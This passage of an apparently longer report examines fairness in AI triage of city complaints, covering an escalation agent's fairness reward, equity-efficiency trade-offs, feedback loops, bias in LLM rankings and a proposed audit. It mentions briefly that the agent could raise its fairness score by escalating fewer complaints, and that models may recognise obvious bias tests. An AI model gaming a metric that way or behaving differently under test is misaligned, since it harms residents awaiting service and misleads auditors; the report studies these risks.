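The best possible fairness score is zero, which means both areas get the same number of correct escalations per problem. Suppose residents of each area file 100 complaints, and the agent correctly escalates 20 from each. The rate per complaint is 0.2 in both areas. But if the richer area has 100 problems and the poorer one has 200, half of them unreported, the rates per problem are 0.2 and 0.1. The fairness score is −0.1, and the agent can improve it by escalating more complaints from the poorer area.

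The agent could also improve its fairness score by correctly escalating only ten complaints from the richer area, which would help nobody. The other parts of the reward have to discourage that. The formula also leaves out the middle fifth of tracts, so the agent could neglect them without losing any fairness points. Aldridge and colleagues give another version that fixes this by comparing every pair of groups and penalising the largest gap. Both versions count escalations, not the days until an inspection, so two areas could get equal scores even if inspectors reached one much later.

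### The claim of near-parity

Aldridge and colleagues report that under the department's current rules, the poorest fifth of tracts get fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest fifth, even for complaints of similar severity. Tracts with more Black and Hispanic residents also get fewer. Agents trained without the fairness component narrowed the income gap but did not close it. An agent trained with it came close to parity between income groups, and throughput fell by about 4–7%.

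The department responded to 58,160 non-emergency complaints in the year to June 2025, and a loss of that size would mean responding to about 2,300 to 4,100 fewer. A city might well accept that in return for equal service. But Aldridge and colleagues do not give the size of the gap before or after, or a margin of error, so "near-parity" could describe quite different results. The finding also depends on how they counted the problems in each area.

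### A formula that works backwards

Aldridge and colleagues want to correct for residents who do not report problems. They estimate each area's reporting propensity, the chance that residents report a problem, from duplicate reports, and they credit the method to Liu and colleagues. In the original method, more duplicates over the same period mean faster reporting. The formula in *Scaling the Queue* reverses this:

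reporting propensity = 1 − (duplicate reports ÷ all reports)

estimated problems = all reports ÷ reporting propensity

Suppose an area sends 100 reports about 25 problems. Seventy-five of the reports are duplicates, so the propensity is 0.25 and the formula estimates 400 problems. Another area sends 100 reports about 100 different problems, with no duplicates, so its propensity is 1 and the formula estimates 100 problems. The second area therefore appears to report everything, and the first appears to leave most of its problems unreported even though its residents reported each one four times on average.

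The last column of this table shows what the original logic would give if every problem stayed open equally long and reports arrived at a steady average rate:

| Reports | Different problems reported | Propensity in *Scaling the Queue* | Its estimate of all problems | Estimate with the original logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 400 | about 26 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 125 | about 216 |
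| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | no upper limit |

With an average of four reports per problem, hardly any problem goes unreported, so the true number of problems is barely above 25. But when most reported problems have only one report, many others probably have none.

This error could make the fairness part harm the people it should help. Liu and colleagues found that richer tracts tend to report faster, so those tracts should produce more duplicates. The formula would then overestimate their problems and make them look neglected. In the example, it estimates 400 problems in the area with 25 known problems and 100 in the area with 100. If the agent can correctly escalate ten complaints, it gets a perfect fairness score by escalating eight from the first area and two from the second, because 8 ÷ 400 equals 2 ÷ 100. Per known problem, the area that reports readily gets 16 times as many escalations.

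For tracts with fewer than ten duplicates, Aldridge and colleagues would predict the propensity from income, education, English skills and the share of renters instead of applying the formula directly. But they would fit the model for that prediction to tracts where they had used the formula, so it would carry over the same mistake.

Their main safeguard would not catch it either. They recommend suspending the software if the gap between groups exceeds 0.05, but they calculate that gap from the same estimates, and in the example it is zero. Even with correct estimates, the limit is loose when escalations are rare. If the agent escalated 5% of problems in richer areas and 1% in poorer ones, the gap would be 0.04, and the software could stay in use.

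Aldridge and colleagues do not make clear whether their reported results use the formula. They describe the correction in one place as a step that must come before the fairness calculation, but elsewhere they call it the "highest-priority extension" of their work and leave it to future research. If they used raw complaint counts, near-parity means equal treatment per complaint, which they themselves argue hides neglect in areas where people report less. If they used the formula, near-parity may favour areas that report readily. Either way, they have not shown that the agent gave rich and poor areas equal service for the problems they actually have.

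The department could probably apply the original method instead. It can already recognise duplicates, since its count of 150,812 complaints in fiscal year 2019 excluded them, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings' Response and Follow-up to Complaints*.

### Where the agents lost to a simple rule

For lift complaints, the department's current rule beat every agent. Aldridge and colleagues tested the policies over a simulated four weeks, using records from 2020 to 2025. A score closer to zero is better:

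| Policy for lift complaints | Score |
|---|---|
| Balanced, the department's current rule | −413,777 |
| Tail, another simple rule | −420,387 |
| DQN, an agent that estimates the long-run value of each action | −431,596 |
| REINFORCE, an agent that repeats actions that led to high rewards | −463,117 |
| Random choice | −490,276 |

The paper's text gives different figures for some of these policies, including about −446,000 for the current rule and −459,119 for DQN, but the current rule still scores best. The result matters because the department most needs help with lifts.

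Location also strongly influenced the REINFORCE agent for lifts. One of its five most important inputs was whether a complaint came from Community Board 12, a mostly Latino, lower-income district in northern Manhattan. The district had many unresolved complaints, so this may have helped its residents. But it shows that an agent can treat ethnic groups differently without any data on ethnicity.

In the boiler data, DQN caught 98.7% of the defects in 167,379 test records, but to do so it flagged 59,439 records, 78% of which had no defect. Aldridge and colleagues defend this by arguing that a missed defect costs 26 times as much as a needless inspection. That ratio leaves out the people whose complaints wait while inspectors visit sound boilers. Compared with REINFORCE, DQN found 560 more defects by flagging 5,591 more records, or about one extra defect for every ten extra inspections. Whether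 that is worthwhile depends on what else the inspectors could have done.

In a simulated year, the REINFORCE agent closed about 101 heat and hot water violations, compared with 80 for random choice. City staff presumably also do better than chance, so this does not show that the agent would improve on them.

The models for general complaint triage failed when Aldridge and colleagues tested them on 2020 data held out from training. The pandemic made 2020 unusual, but a city needs its triage to work in unusual years too. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that the department should not rely on such models before testing them in real operations.

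### What equal waits cost

Aldridge and colleagues support their figure of 4–7% by citing work on service level agreements, the city's promises to respond within a set time. Liu and Garg studied how New York's parks department could divide its tree inspections among the five boroughs and among types of request in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024). They treat each type of request in each borough as a queue, where requests arrive at some average rate and the borough assigns part of its inspectors' time.

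In the proposal's model, the wait depends on spare capacity, the number of inspections a day beyond what new requests need. The chance of waiting longer than *z* days is at most e^(−spare capacity × *z*). Suppose 10 hazards a day arrive in a borough that can inspect 12, leaving two to spare. The borough can then promise to inspect 90% of them within about 1.2 days. If it loses an eighth of its capacity and can inspect only 10.5 a day, the promised wait quadruples to 4.6 days.

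Liu and Garg define the price of equity as the efficiency that a city gives up by choosing the most equal plan over the most efficient one. Suppose a busy borough gets 40 requests a day and a quiet one gets ten, all equally dangerous, and the city has three spare inspections a day to divide between them:

| Plan | Spare inspections (busy, quiet) | Promised wait, busy borough | Promised wait, quiet borough | Average over all requests |
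|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 2 and 1 | 1.15 days | 2.30 days | 1.38 days |
| Most equal | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.54 days | 1.54 days | 1.54 days |

The efficient plan gives the busy borough shorter waits because more people benefit there. Making the waits equal raises the average wait by 11%. If both boroughs had the same number of requests, equal waits would not raise the average. With twice the spare capacity, the increase would still be 11%, but that would be about two hours instead of four.

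In 2024, Liu and Garg called this price small in realistic settings. In a revised version from 2026, they call it "non-negligible", so their work no longer supports the claim in *Scaling the Queue* as well as it did. The revised estimates come from a simulation based on 75,076 inspection requests from 2019. Liu and Garg kept the number of inspections on each day as it was but changed which boroughs and types of request got them. They measured efficiency by the median wait for each type of request, weighted by its importance, and counted a request that nobody inspected as a 100-day wait. For fairness, they took the gap between the best-served and worst-served boroughs for each type. These are the changes from what the parks department actually did:

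| Plan, designed with 2019 data | Cost of delay, 2019 | Borough gap, 2019 | Cost of delay, 2022 | Borough gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | −20.0% | −17.5% | −34.0% | −37.9% |
| Most equal | −9.8% | −57.4% | −28.2% | −46.8% |
| Balanced | −19.2% | −55.3% | −33.5% | −50.5% |

On the 2019 data, the most equal plan was 12.8% less efficient than the most efficient one, but the balanced plan was nearly as equal and gave up only 1% of efficiency. All three plans beat current practice on both measures, in 2019 and in later years. Fairness and speed conflict only once a city is using its inspectors well, which the parks department apparently was not doing. It also publicly promised to respond to illegal tree damage within eight days and to hazards within 14, although it usually inspected hazards first.

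In many boroughs, the improved plans leave up to 80–90% of some less important requests, such as pruning, uninspected, a drawback that the averages partly obscure. The plans also aim for equality between boroughs, though boroughs contain both rich and poor areas. They ignore the delay before somebody reports a problem, but Liu and Garg note that a city could add it to the calculation. The parks department has not adopted any of the plans.

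Liu and Garg's results make it plausible that fairness would reduce efficiency only slightly, but they do not confirm the 4–7% figure, which measures lost throughput in handling buildings complaints. Liu and Garg measured delay in tree inspections.

### Complaints that leave no record of harm

Software that learns from its own decisions can become less fair over time. If it defers a complaint about a cracked wall and no inspector goes, the department records no violation. When the department retrains the software on these records, the complaint may look like a false alarm. The software then defers similar complaints more often, and inspectors find even fewer violations in the places they rarely visit.

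Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved in a mathematical model that policing software can keep sending officers to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. The software sends officers where they have recorded crime before, and they record more crime there because that is where they are. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it. *Beyond Ads* (2021) extends the concern to public inspections, where visits are expensive and most sites do not get one.

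People create the same gap in the records. New York's parks department has no risk ratings for trees that nobody inspected, according to Liu and Garg. The city's housing agency, which enforces heating rules, claimed to have resolved 99% of heat and hot water problems in the winter of 2025–26. It later admitted that it had closed many complaints without an inspection, according to New York Focus' *New York City's Most Serious Housing Violations Stay Open for Months* (2026). Software trained on those records could count a complaint as resolved when the flat still has no heat.

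Aldridge and colleagues propose to break the loop by regularly escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints. Suppose software gives low priority to 1,000 complaints in a richer district, 20 of which concern real dangers, and 1,000 in a poorer one, 100 of which do. If the department defers them all, it will have no record of the dangers in either district. If it inspects 100 random complaints from each, it should find about two dangers in the richer district and ten in the poorer one. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 20 and 100. The exact numbers would vary by chance, but a difference this large would usually be detectable.

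The choice has to be random because if staff picked the complaints that worried them most, they would learn little about those that sounded harmless, some of which may be serious problems that residents described badly. Aldridge and colleagues also suggest adding a bonus to the reward for escalating complaints from tracts with few recent escalations. The bonus would direct attention to neglected areas, but it would not show how often the software is wrong about low-priority complaints overall.

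Random inspections take time from complaints that look more urgent, but the department would not need many. A sample of 2% of a year's non-emergency complaints would require about 1,500 visits, or 0.4% of the 379,691 inspections the department completed in the year to June 2025.

Getting inside homes is a harder problem. From July to October 2025, inspectors gained access in only 31% of complaints about illegally converted homes, such as those divided into extra flats. At that rate, if they visited 100 such homes at random, they would get into about 31. Those might be the safer ones, since owners and tenants with something to hide have more reason not to open the door. The department should record the rest as unknown, not safe, and try them again. Otherwise the random sample, like the deferred complaints, would lead the software to treat uninspected homes as safe.

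## How to audit a priority ranking instead of single decisions

The tests of police calls, medical cases and consumer complaints examined a model's decisions one case at a time. But in a city's queue, a resident whose complaint gets the right urgency rating can still wait longer if the model wrongly moves other complaints ahead of it. A rating that is slightly too low may delay a complaint by a few hours or several weeks, depending on how busy the inspectors are.

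### Why small errors cause long waits

Suppose one inspector handles two equally large classes of complaint, urgent and non-urgent. Complaints arrive at random, and a job takes one day on average, though some take much longer (an exponential distribution). After each job, the inspector takes the oldest urgent complaint and turns to the non-urgent ones only if no urgent complaint is waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean wait before the inspector starts on a complaint:

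urgent wait = load ÷ (1 − urgent load)

non-urgent wait = urgent wait ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of the inspector's time that complaints take up, and the urgent load is the part that comes from urgent ones. At 90% load, the urgent load is 45%, so the urgent wait is 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6 days:

| Load | Urgent wait | Non-urgent wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.86 days | 2.1 days |
| 90% | 1.6 days | 16.4 days |

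Putting an urgent complaint in the wrong class therefore makes its expected wait 2.5 times as long at 60% load and ten times as long at 90%. If several inspectors shared the queue, both waits would be shorter, but their ratio would stay the same.

Suppose a model wrongly demotes 20% of one area's urgent complaints and 10% of another's. It also wrongly promotes an equal number of non-urgent complaints, so the classes stay the same size. At 90% load, the mean wait for an urgent complaint is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 16.4 = 4.6 days in the first area and 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 16.4 = 3.1 days in the second. At 60% load, the waits are 1.1 and 1.0 days. The same error rates produce a gap of a day and a half in a busy office and about three hours in a quieter one. A heating team that tests its software in summer could therefore badly underestimate the harm in January.

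*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) and *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) use similar two-class models for software that flags urgent scans for radiologists. If staff interrupted a non-urgent job whenever an urgent one arrived, the waits at 90% load would be about 0.8 days for urgent jobs and 17.2 days for non-urgent ones, so demotion would add even more delay.

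### Five measures of a fair ranking

The measures below assume that the city knows which complaints were truly urgent. They compare two areas, North and South.

The simplest is the undertriage rate for each area:

undertriage rate = urgent complaints rated too low ÷ all urgent complaints

A model might rate 20 of North's 100 urgent complaints too low, but only 10 of South's 100. Comparing these error rates is fair only if the complaints have the same true urgency. If most of North's urgent complaints are borderline and most of South's are extreme, North will have a higher error rate even if the model ignores where complaints come from.

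Undertriage rates do not show whose complaints go ahead of whose. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a measure for this, which they call xAUC:

xAUC(North, South) = chance that a random urgent complaint from North outranks a random non-urgent complaint from South

The city compares xAUC(North, South) with the reverse, xAUC(South, North). Suppose North has urgent complaints with scores of 8 and 5 and non-urgent ones with scores of 4 and 2. South has urgent complaints at 9 and 7 and non-urgent ones at 6 and 3. North's urgent complaints score higher than South's non-urgent ones in three of four comparisons, because 5 is below 6, so xAUC(North, South) is 75%. South's urgent complaints score higher than North's non-urgent ones in all four, so xAUC(South, North) is 100%. A tie would count as half. The two xAUCs differ even though the model ranks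 the complaints perfectly within each area.

Calibration by group asks whether a score means the same thing everywhere:

share of complaints with score *s* that are truly urgent = *s*, in every area

If the model gives each of 100 complaints from North and 100 from South a 70% chance of being urgent, about 70 from each area should turn out to be urgent. If 90 from North and 50 from South are urgent, the model underestimates the urgency of complaints from North and overestimates it for South.

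Rank displacement measures what a change of wording does to a complaint's place in the queue:

rank displacement = place of the reworded complaint − place of the original

The auditor rewrites one complaint, for example in dialect, and keeps every other complaint the same. If the rewritten complaint drops from place 12 to place 31, its displacement is 19. With 15 inspections a day, its inspection moves from the first day to the third. The auditor should use a real day's queue, because the same change in score can move a complaint 40 places where scores are close together and none where they are far apart.

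The last measure looks only at who gets an inspection that day:

share within capacity = an area's complaints in the first *k* places ÷ all complaints from that area

Suppose the city can do *k* = 30 inspections and each area has 100 complaints. If 10 of North's complaints and 20 of South's rank in the first 30, then 10% of North's complaints and 20% of South's get inspected. That might be fair if South had twice as many urgent problems, so the city should also count urgent complaints alone. If each area has 20 urgent complaints, and 9 of North's and 18 of South's rank in the first 30, the shares are 45% and 90%.

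### When two measures disagree

A model can pass on calibration and fail on undertriage. Suppose it gives every complaint either an 80% or a 20% chance of being urgent, and the city treats only the 80% group as urgent:

| Area | Complaints scored 80% | Truly urgent | Complaints scored 20% | Truly urgent | Undertriage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 25 | 20 | 75 | 15 | 43% |
| South | 75 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 8% |

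The scores are perfectly calibrated in both areas, but the model misses 15 of North's 35 urgent complaints and only 5 of South's 65. North's urgent complaints outrank South's non-urgent ones 57% of the time, compared with 92% for South's urgent complaints against North's non-urgent ones.

Kallus and Zhou found such a conflict in data from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They trained their own model to give higher scores to defendants who seemed less likely to reoffend. Its scores were well calibrated for both Black and white defendants, and it ranked people within each group about equally well (0.737 and 0.701, where 0.5 is chance). But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outranked a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

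Kallus and Zhou nearly removed the gap by transforming the scores of Black defendants. This brought the two figures to about 72% and lowered overall ranking accuracy only from 0.743 to 0.730. But people with the same original score would then get different scores because of their race, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Kallus and Zhou present their measure as a way to find problems, not as a target to optimise.

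When areas have different shares of urgent complaints, calibrated scores generally can't also have equal error rates unless the model predicts perfectly. For a complaint queue, undertriage matters more than calibration because it determines who waits. If the scores are calibrated but undertriage differs between areas, the best remedy is usually more information. North's complaints may score low because their work orders leave out the room temperature or who lives in the flat.

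### How a language model builds the ranking

A language model can score each complaint separately, compare complaints in pairs or order a whole list at once. These methods fail in different ways, so an auditor may learn little about one by testing another.

Scoring 200 complaints separately takes only 200 requests, and a new complaint does not change the others' scores. But a five-level scale produces many ties. If the top 20 complaints are clearly urgent, 90 share the next level, and the city can inspect 30, the scores do not determine which ten of the 90 come next. If the city takes the oldest first, residents who report quickly gain an advantage that no test of the model's ratings would reveal.

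The order of the answer options can also change a rating. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models. Several were new "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of text and are meant for jobs such as routing tickets. Swapping the first two options changed from 0% to 73% of the answers, depending on the model.

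In pairwise comparison, the language model chooses the more urgent of two complaints, and does this for many pairs. With 200 complaints there are 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, so a city would probably compare only a sample. Rank Centrality is one way to turn the choices into a ranking. It models a random walk from complaint to complaint, usually towards the one that won the comparison, and ranks complaints by how much time the walk would spend at each.

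The answers may contradict each other. A model might put a gas smell above a cracked wall, the wall above a cold flat, and the flat above the gas smell. No ranking can respect all three answers, so the order depends partly on how the software resolves the contradiction. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting these circular triples:

consistency = 1 − circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples

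For 30 complaints, there are 435 pairs and at most 1,120 circular triples. If the model produces 112 of these triples, its consistency score is 0.9. A model that answered by coin flip would score close to zero.

A model can rank a whole list in one request, but its ranking can depend heavily on the order of the input. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small models rank lists of 25 films or books for particular users and shuffled each list 20 times. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.58 to 0.70. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0.6 means they order 20% of pairs differently.

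Combining three shuffled runs raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. A slower method, which picks the top item, removes it and reshuffles the rest, reached 0.76 to 0.83 but needed 25 passes through the model. Another correction most often put at least one relevant item in the top five, but its rankings barely agreed with each other (tau below 0.13). A city that tested only accuracy might therefore choose the least stable method.

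Models also differ in which list positions they favour. In one of Bito and colleagues' models, items near the start of the list were less likely to reach the top five. *ResRank* (2026) tested a model that ranks documents. It worked best when the documents most likely to be relevant came first, and reversing that order lowered the average score by more than 6 points. If a city lists complaints by arrival time, either kind of model could give a complaint higher or lower priority because of how quickly it was reported. Shuffling the list spreads this effect evenly, although some residents will still get a worse place by chance.

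### Demographic bias in rankings

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that the same models could favour a group when rating people one at a time but disadvantage it when ranking them side by side. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education and used names to suggest the claimant's race and gender. When 14 models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked appeals, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants.

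These effects are tiny, but an obvious test, using appeals that differ only in the names, can make them look even smaller. In that test, nearly all the models split $10,000 equally. When Lukk mixed different appeals and rotated the names among them, the average gap by race rose from $36 to $121.

The cause of the hardship mattered more. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose hardship resulted from their own choice. A tenant who writes "my son broke the radiator" might rank below one who blames the landlord, though both flats are equally cold. A city could include this pair of complaints in its wording tests.

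Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. In medical triage, the case most like a complaint queue, they could have missed a penalty more than three times that size.

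List order had the clearest effect on their rankings. The candidate listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places. In standardised terms, this effect was about twice the largest demographic difference, though the margins of error overlap.

Neither study found large racial bias in rankings, but both used only names to signal race. So they do not show how a model would rank a complaint in dialect or one with a badly transcribed address.

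A model's probabilities can also be biased when its answers are identical. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested models with questions about people from a standard bias test. Across models and types of bias, 97 of 143 scores were statistically significant, and 94 of those matched the stereotype. The commercial model Jev chose "unknown" for 99.5% of the questions that lacked enough information, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. If a city sorted complaints by such probabilities, the bias could make some people wait longer even if it changed no labels.

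### Ranking homeless households

Homeless services have long had to rank people for scarce places. Many US communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about health, housing history and other risks into a vulnerability score. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had two small language models rank real households in St. Louis by comparing their questionnaire answers in pairs. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to protect the data, and the rankings did not decide who got housing.

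The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Each model produced two rankings:

| | Single adults (325) | Families (698) | Young people (561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against VI-SPDAT score | −0.18 and −0.19 | −0.07 and −0.20 | −0.15 and −0.16 |
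| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT score | 0.12 and 0.07 | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue depended more on which run the city used than on the household's answers. Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs, so some of the disagreement probably comes from sampling. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so a current model might do much better, but the result shows why one run is not enough.

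The VI-SPDAT has its own flaws, so the models' low match with it does not prove that they were wrong. The score was moderately good at predicting which single adults received intensive housing help (0.69, where 0.5 is chance), and better than either model, but it was little better than chance for families and young people. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Los Angeles once used VI-SPDAT scores to order its housing queue, and white clients tended to score higher than others. A model that matched the score perfectly would reproduce that gap.

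Models may also use a different standard for who should come first. In a separate test with ten pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again. Seven favoured the household with the lower risk for the scarcer, more intensive help, although US homeless services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. A city that asks a model for "priority" without defining it may get a ranking by expected success instead of need.

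In their 2026 sequel, Pokharel and colleagues compared three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency-room records. Llama contradicted itself least within a run in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs, but it contradicted itself most within a run in three of the four datasets. The researchers therefore suggest a pilot that compares all 435 pairs of 30 cases. If the pilot produces many circular triples, in which the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, more comparisons will not make its judgements consistent. If it produces few circular triples but repeated rankings still differ, the city should compare more pairs. These checks do not measure bias, since a model that always put one group last would pass both.

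Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, did measure gaps between groups. They used records of 471 clients of a street outreach organisation to predict the best housing each person would reach, from remaining on the street to permanent supportive housing. Their models did not rank anyone. The fairness measure was how far each group's rate of correct predictions differed from the overall rate, for people who reached the same type of housing:

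| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, an older method | 61.2% | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Llama 70B, trained on past cases | 70.2% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| The same, with summaries of case notes | 68.6% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |
| The same, with summaries and a hint about past housing | 68.6% | 6.0 points | 47.0 points |

The summaries seemed to make the errors more equal, while the hint, which pointed the model to the most predictive fact in the record, seemed to make them much less equal. Both results are uncertain because the test group was small. Lee and colleagues set aside 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people. About 14 of them would be women, given four men for every woman, and those women were spread over four outcomes, so one or two people could change a gap by many points.

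Even a perfect prediction of who will get housing would be a poor basis for priority, because it would reflect who got housing in the past, and landlords' discrimination may have affected that. Ranking people by predicted success could push those the system has failed further down the queue.

### Who decides what was truly urgent?

Every measure above except rank displacement needs a standard for true urgency. A city can set that standard by asking experts to rate complaints, looking at what inspectors later found, or doing both.

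An expert panel like the one in the ChatGPT Health study can rate every complaint in a sample, including those that no inspector visited. But if the panel reads only the work order, it may repeat the model's mistake. If the work order's summary leaves out a newborn in a cold flat, the experts will also call the complaint routine, and the audit will count an undertriaged case as correct. The panel should have the original call or message, with an interpreter if necessary, and should not see the model's rating. Hiding the caller's name and address reduces bias further, but listeners will still hear an accent. The city could give some panel members a careful transcript instead of the recording and check whether their ratings differ from the listeners' ratings.

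Inspections provide facts that a caller may not have known, such as a cracked boiler. But they can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose North and South each have 100 urgent complaints, and the model rates 40 of North's and 20 of South's too low:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent complaints rated correctly, and confirmed by inspectors | 60, of which 54 | 80, of which 72 |
| Urgent complaints rated too low, and confirmed by inspectors | 40, of which 10 | 20, of which 18 |
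| True undertriage rate | 40% | 20% |
| Undertriage rate in the inspection records | 16% | 20% |

North's true rate is twice South's, but in the records it is lower, because inspectors confirmed only ten of the 40 complaints that the model had missed there. This could happen if inspectors reached North late, when the heating was back on or the tenant had moved out. They might also fail to get in, or look less carefully because the work order was marked "routine". Inspectors also differ from one another, and Liu and Garg cite a study of Chicago food inspections that traced unfair results to individual inspectors' habits.

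Random inspections of low-rated complaints, like those proposed for New York's buildings department, can reduce these problems if inspectors go soon after the complaint arrives and do not see the rating. The city should assign inspectors to areas at random where possible, and send two of them separately to some addresses to see how often they agree.

The expert panel and the inspectors will sometimes disagree for good reasons. A smell of gas is urgent when the resident calls, even if the inspector finds only a bad drain. A city should judge the model's rating by the information available at the time, so the panel's rating is the better standard for it. Inspections are more useful for checking the whole system, including whether the phone questions failed to bring out a danger.

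### An audit that a city could run

A city could start with one type of complaint, such as heating, and choose two or three comparisons in advance, such as between two groups of neighbourhoods or between callers who speak different languages.

1. Write down what "urgent" means, how large a gap would require action, and how the software orders complaints and breaks ties. Keep the same model and instructions throughout the test.
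2. Test stability with 30 complaints. Run the ranking several times with the input in different orders, and count circular triples if the model compares pairs.
3. Draw a random sample of past complaints from each group and have the panel rate them.
4. Calculate undertriage, xAUC, calibration and the share within capacity for each group, with margins of error.
5. Have people from the groups concerned rewrite about 200 complaints without changing the facts. Put one version at a time into a saved copy of a real day's queue, and record the rank displacement.
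6. Lower one group's scores on purpose by a known amount and check that the audit detects it.
7. Use the office's actual load to convert the gaps into days of waiting.

Putting one version at a time into the queue matters because models may recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about racial bias. The deliberate bias in step 6 comes from the same study. When the researchers planted a gap of 0.50 places, their method measured 0.48, but it could not reliably detect planted gaps of 0.10 or less.

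In one extra test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but only because their names had mistakenly been assigned to weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the difference was 0.01. A city should therefore check that each group's test complaints describe the same mix of problems.

The number of complaints needed depends on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two undertriage rates, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many truly urgent complaints:

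7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

| Undertriage rates | Urgent complaints needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 15% and 10% | about 680 |
| 12% and 10% | about 3,840 |

If 10% of complaints are urgent, the panel would have to rate about 2,000 per group to find 200 urgent ones. If 40% of winter heating complaints are urgent, 500 per group would be enough. Ten calls about the same boiler should count as one complaint because they are not independent tests.

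For the rewritten complaints, 200 pairs would be enough to detect an average displacement of five places if individual displacements typically vary by about 25 places. Running a few complaints many times can't replace testing many pairs. With 30 runs per version, Guey and colleagues could reliably detect only shifts of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

The city can do this only if it keeps the right records for each complaint:

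- the original recording or message, the transcript and the work order
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the transcription software
- the score, all the probabilities, the position in the input list and the final place in the queue
- every change that staff made to the priority, and the reason
- the times of the report, the rating, the first visit and the repair, as well as the due date
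- the inspection result, with "no access" separate from "no problem found", and whether the visit was part of a random sample.

Some of the records already exist. New York's 311 data, for example, includes a due date for each request, according to Liu and Garg. Other records, such as the transcripts that Shanghai's supplier must delete, may disappear unless the city keeps its own copies. A city should store details such as language or ethnicity separately from the file the model reads, and let only the auditors link the two.

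The city might be able to run the full audit only once a year, but the 30-complaint test and the 200 rewritten complaints are small enough to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model. The city should also repeat them when it changes the ranking method, since a model that treats dialects fairly when scoring complaints one by one may not treat them fairly when ranking a whole list.
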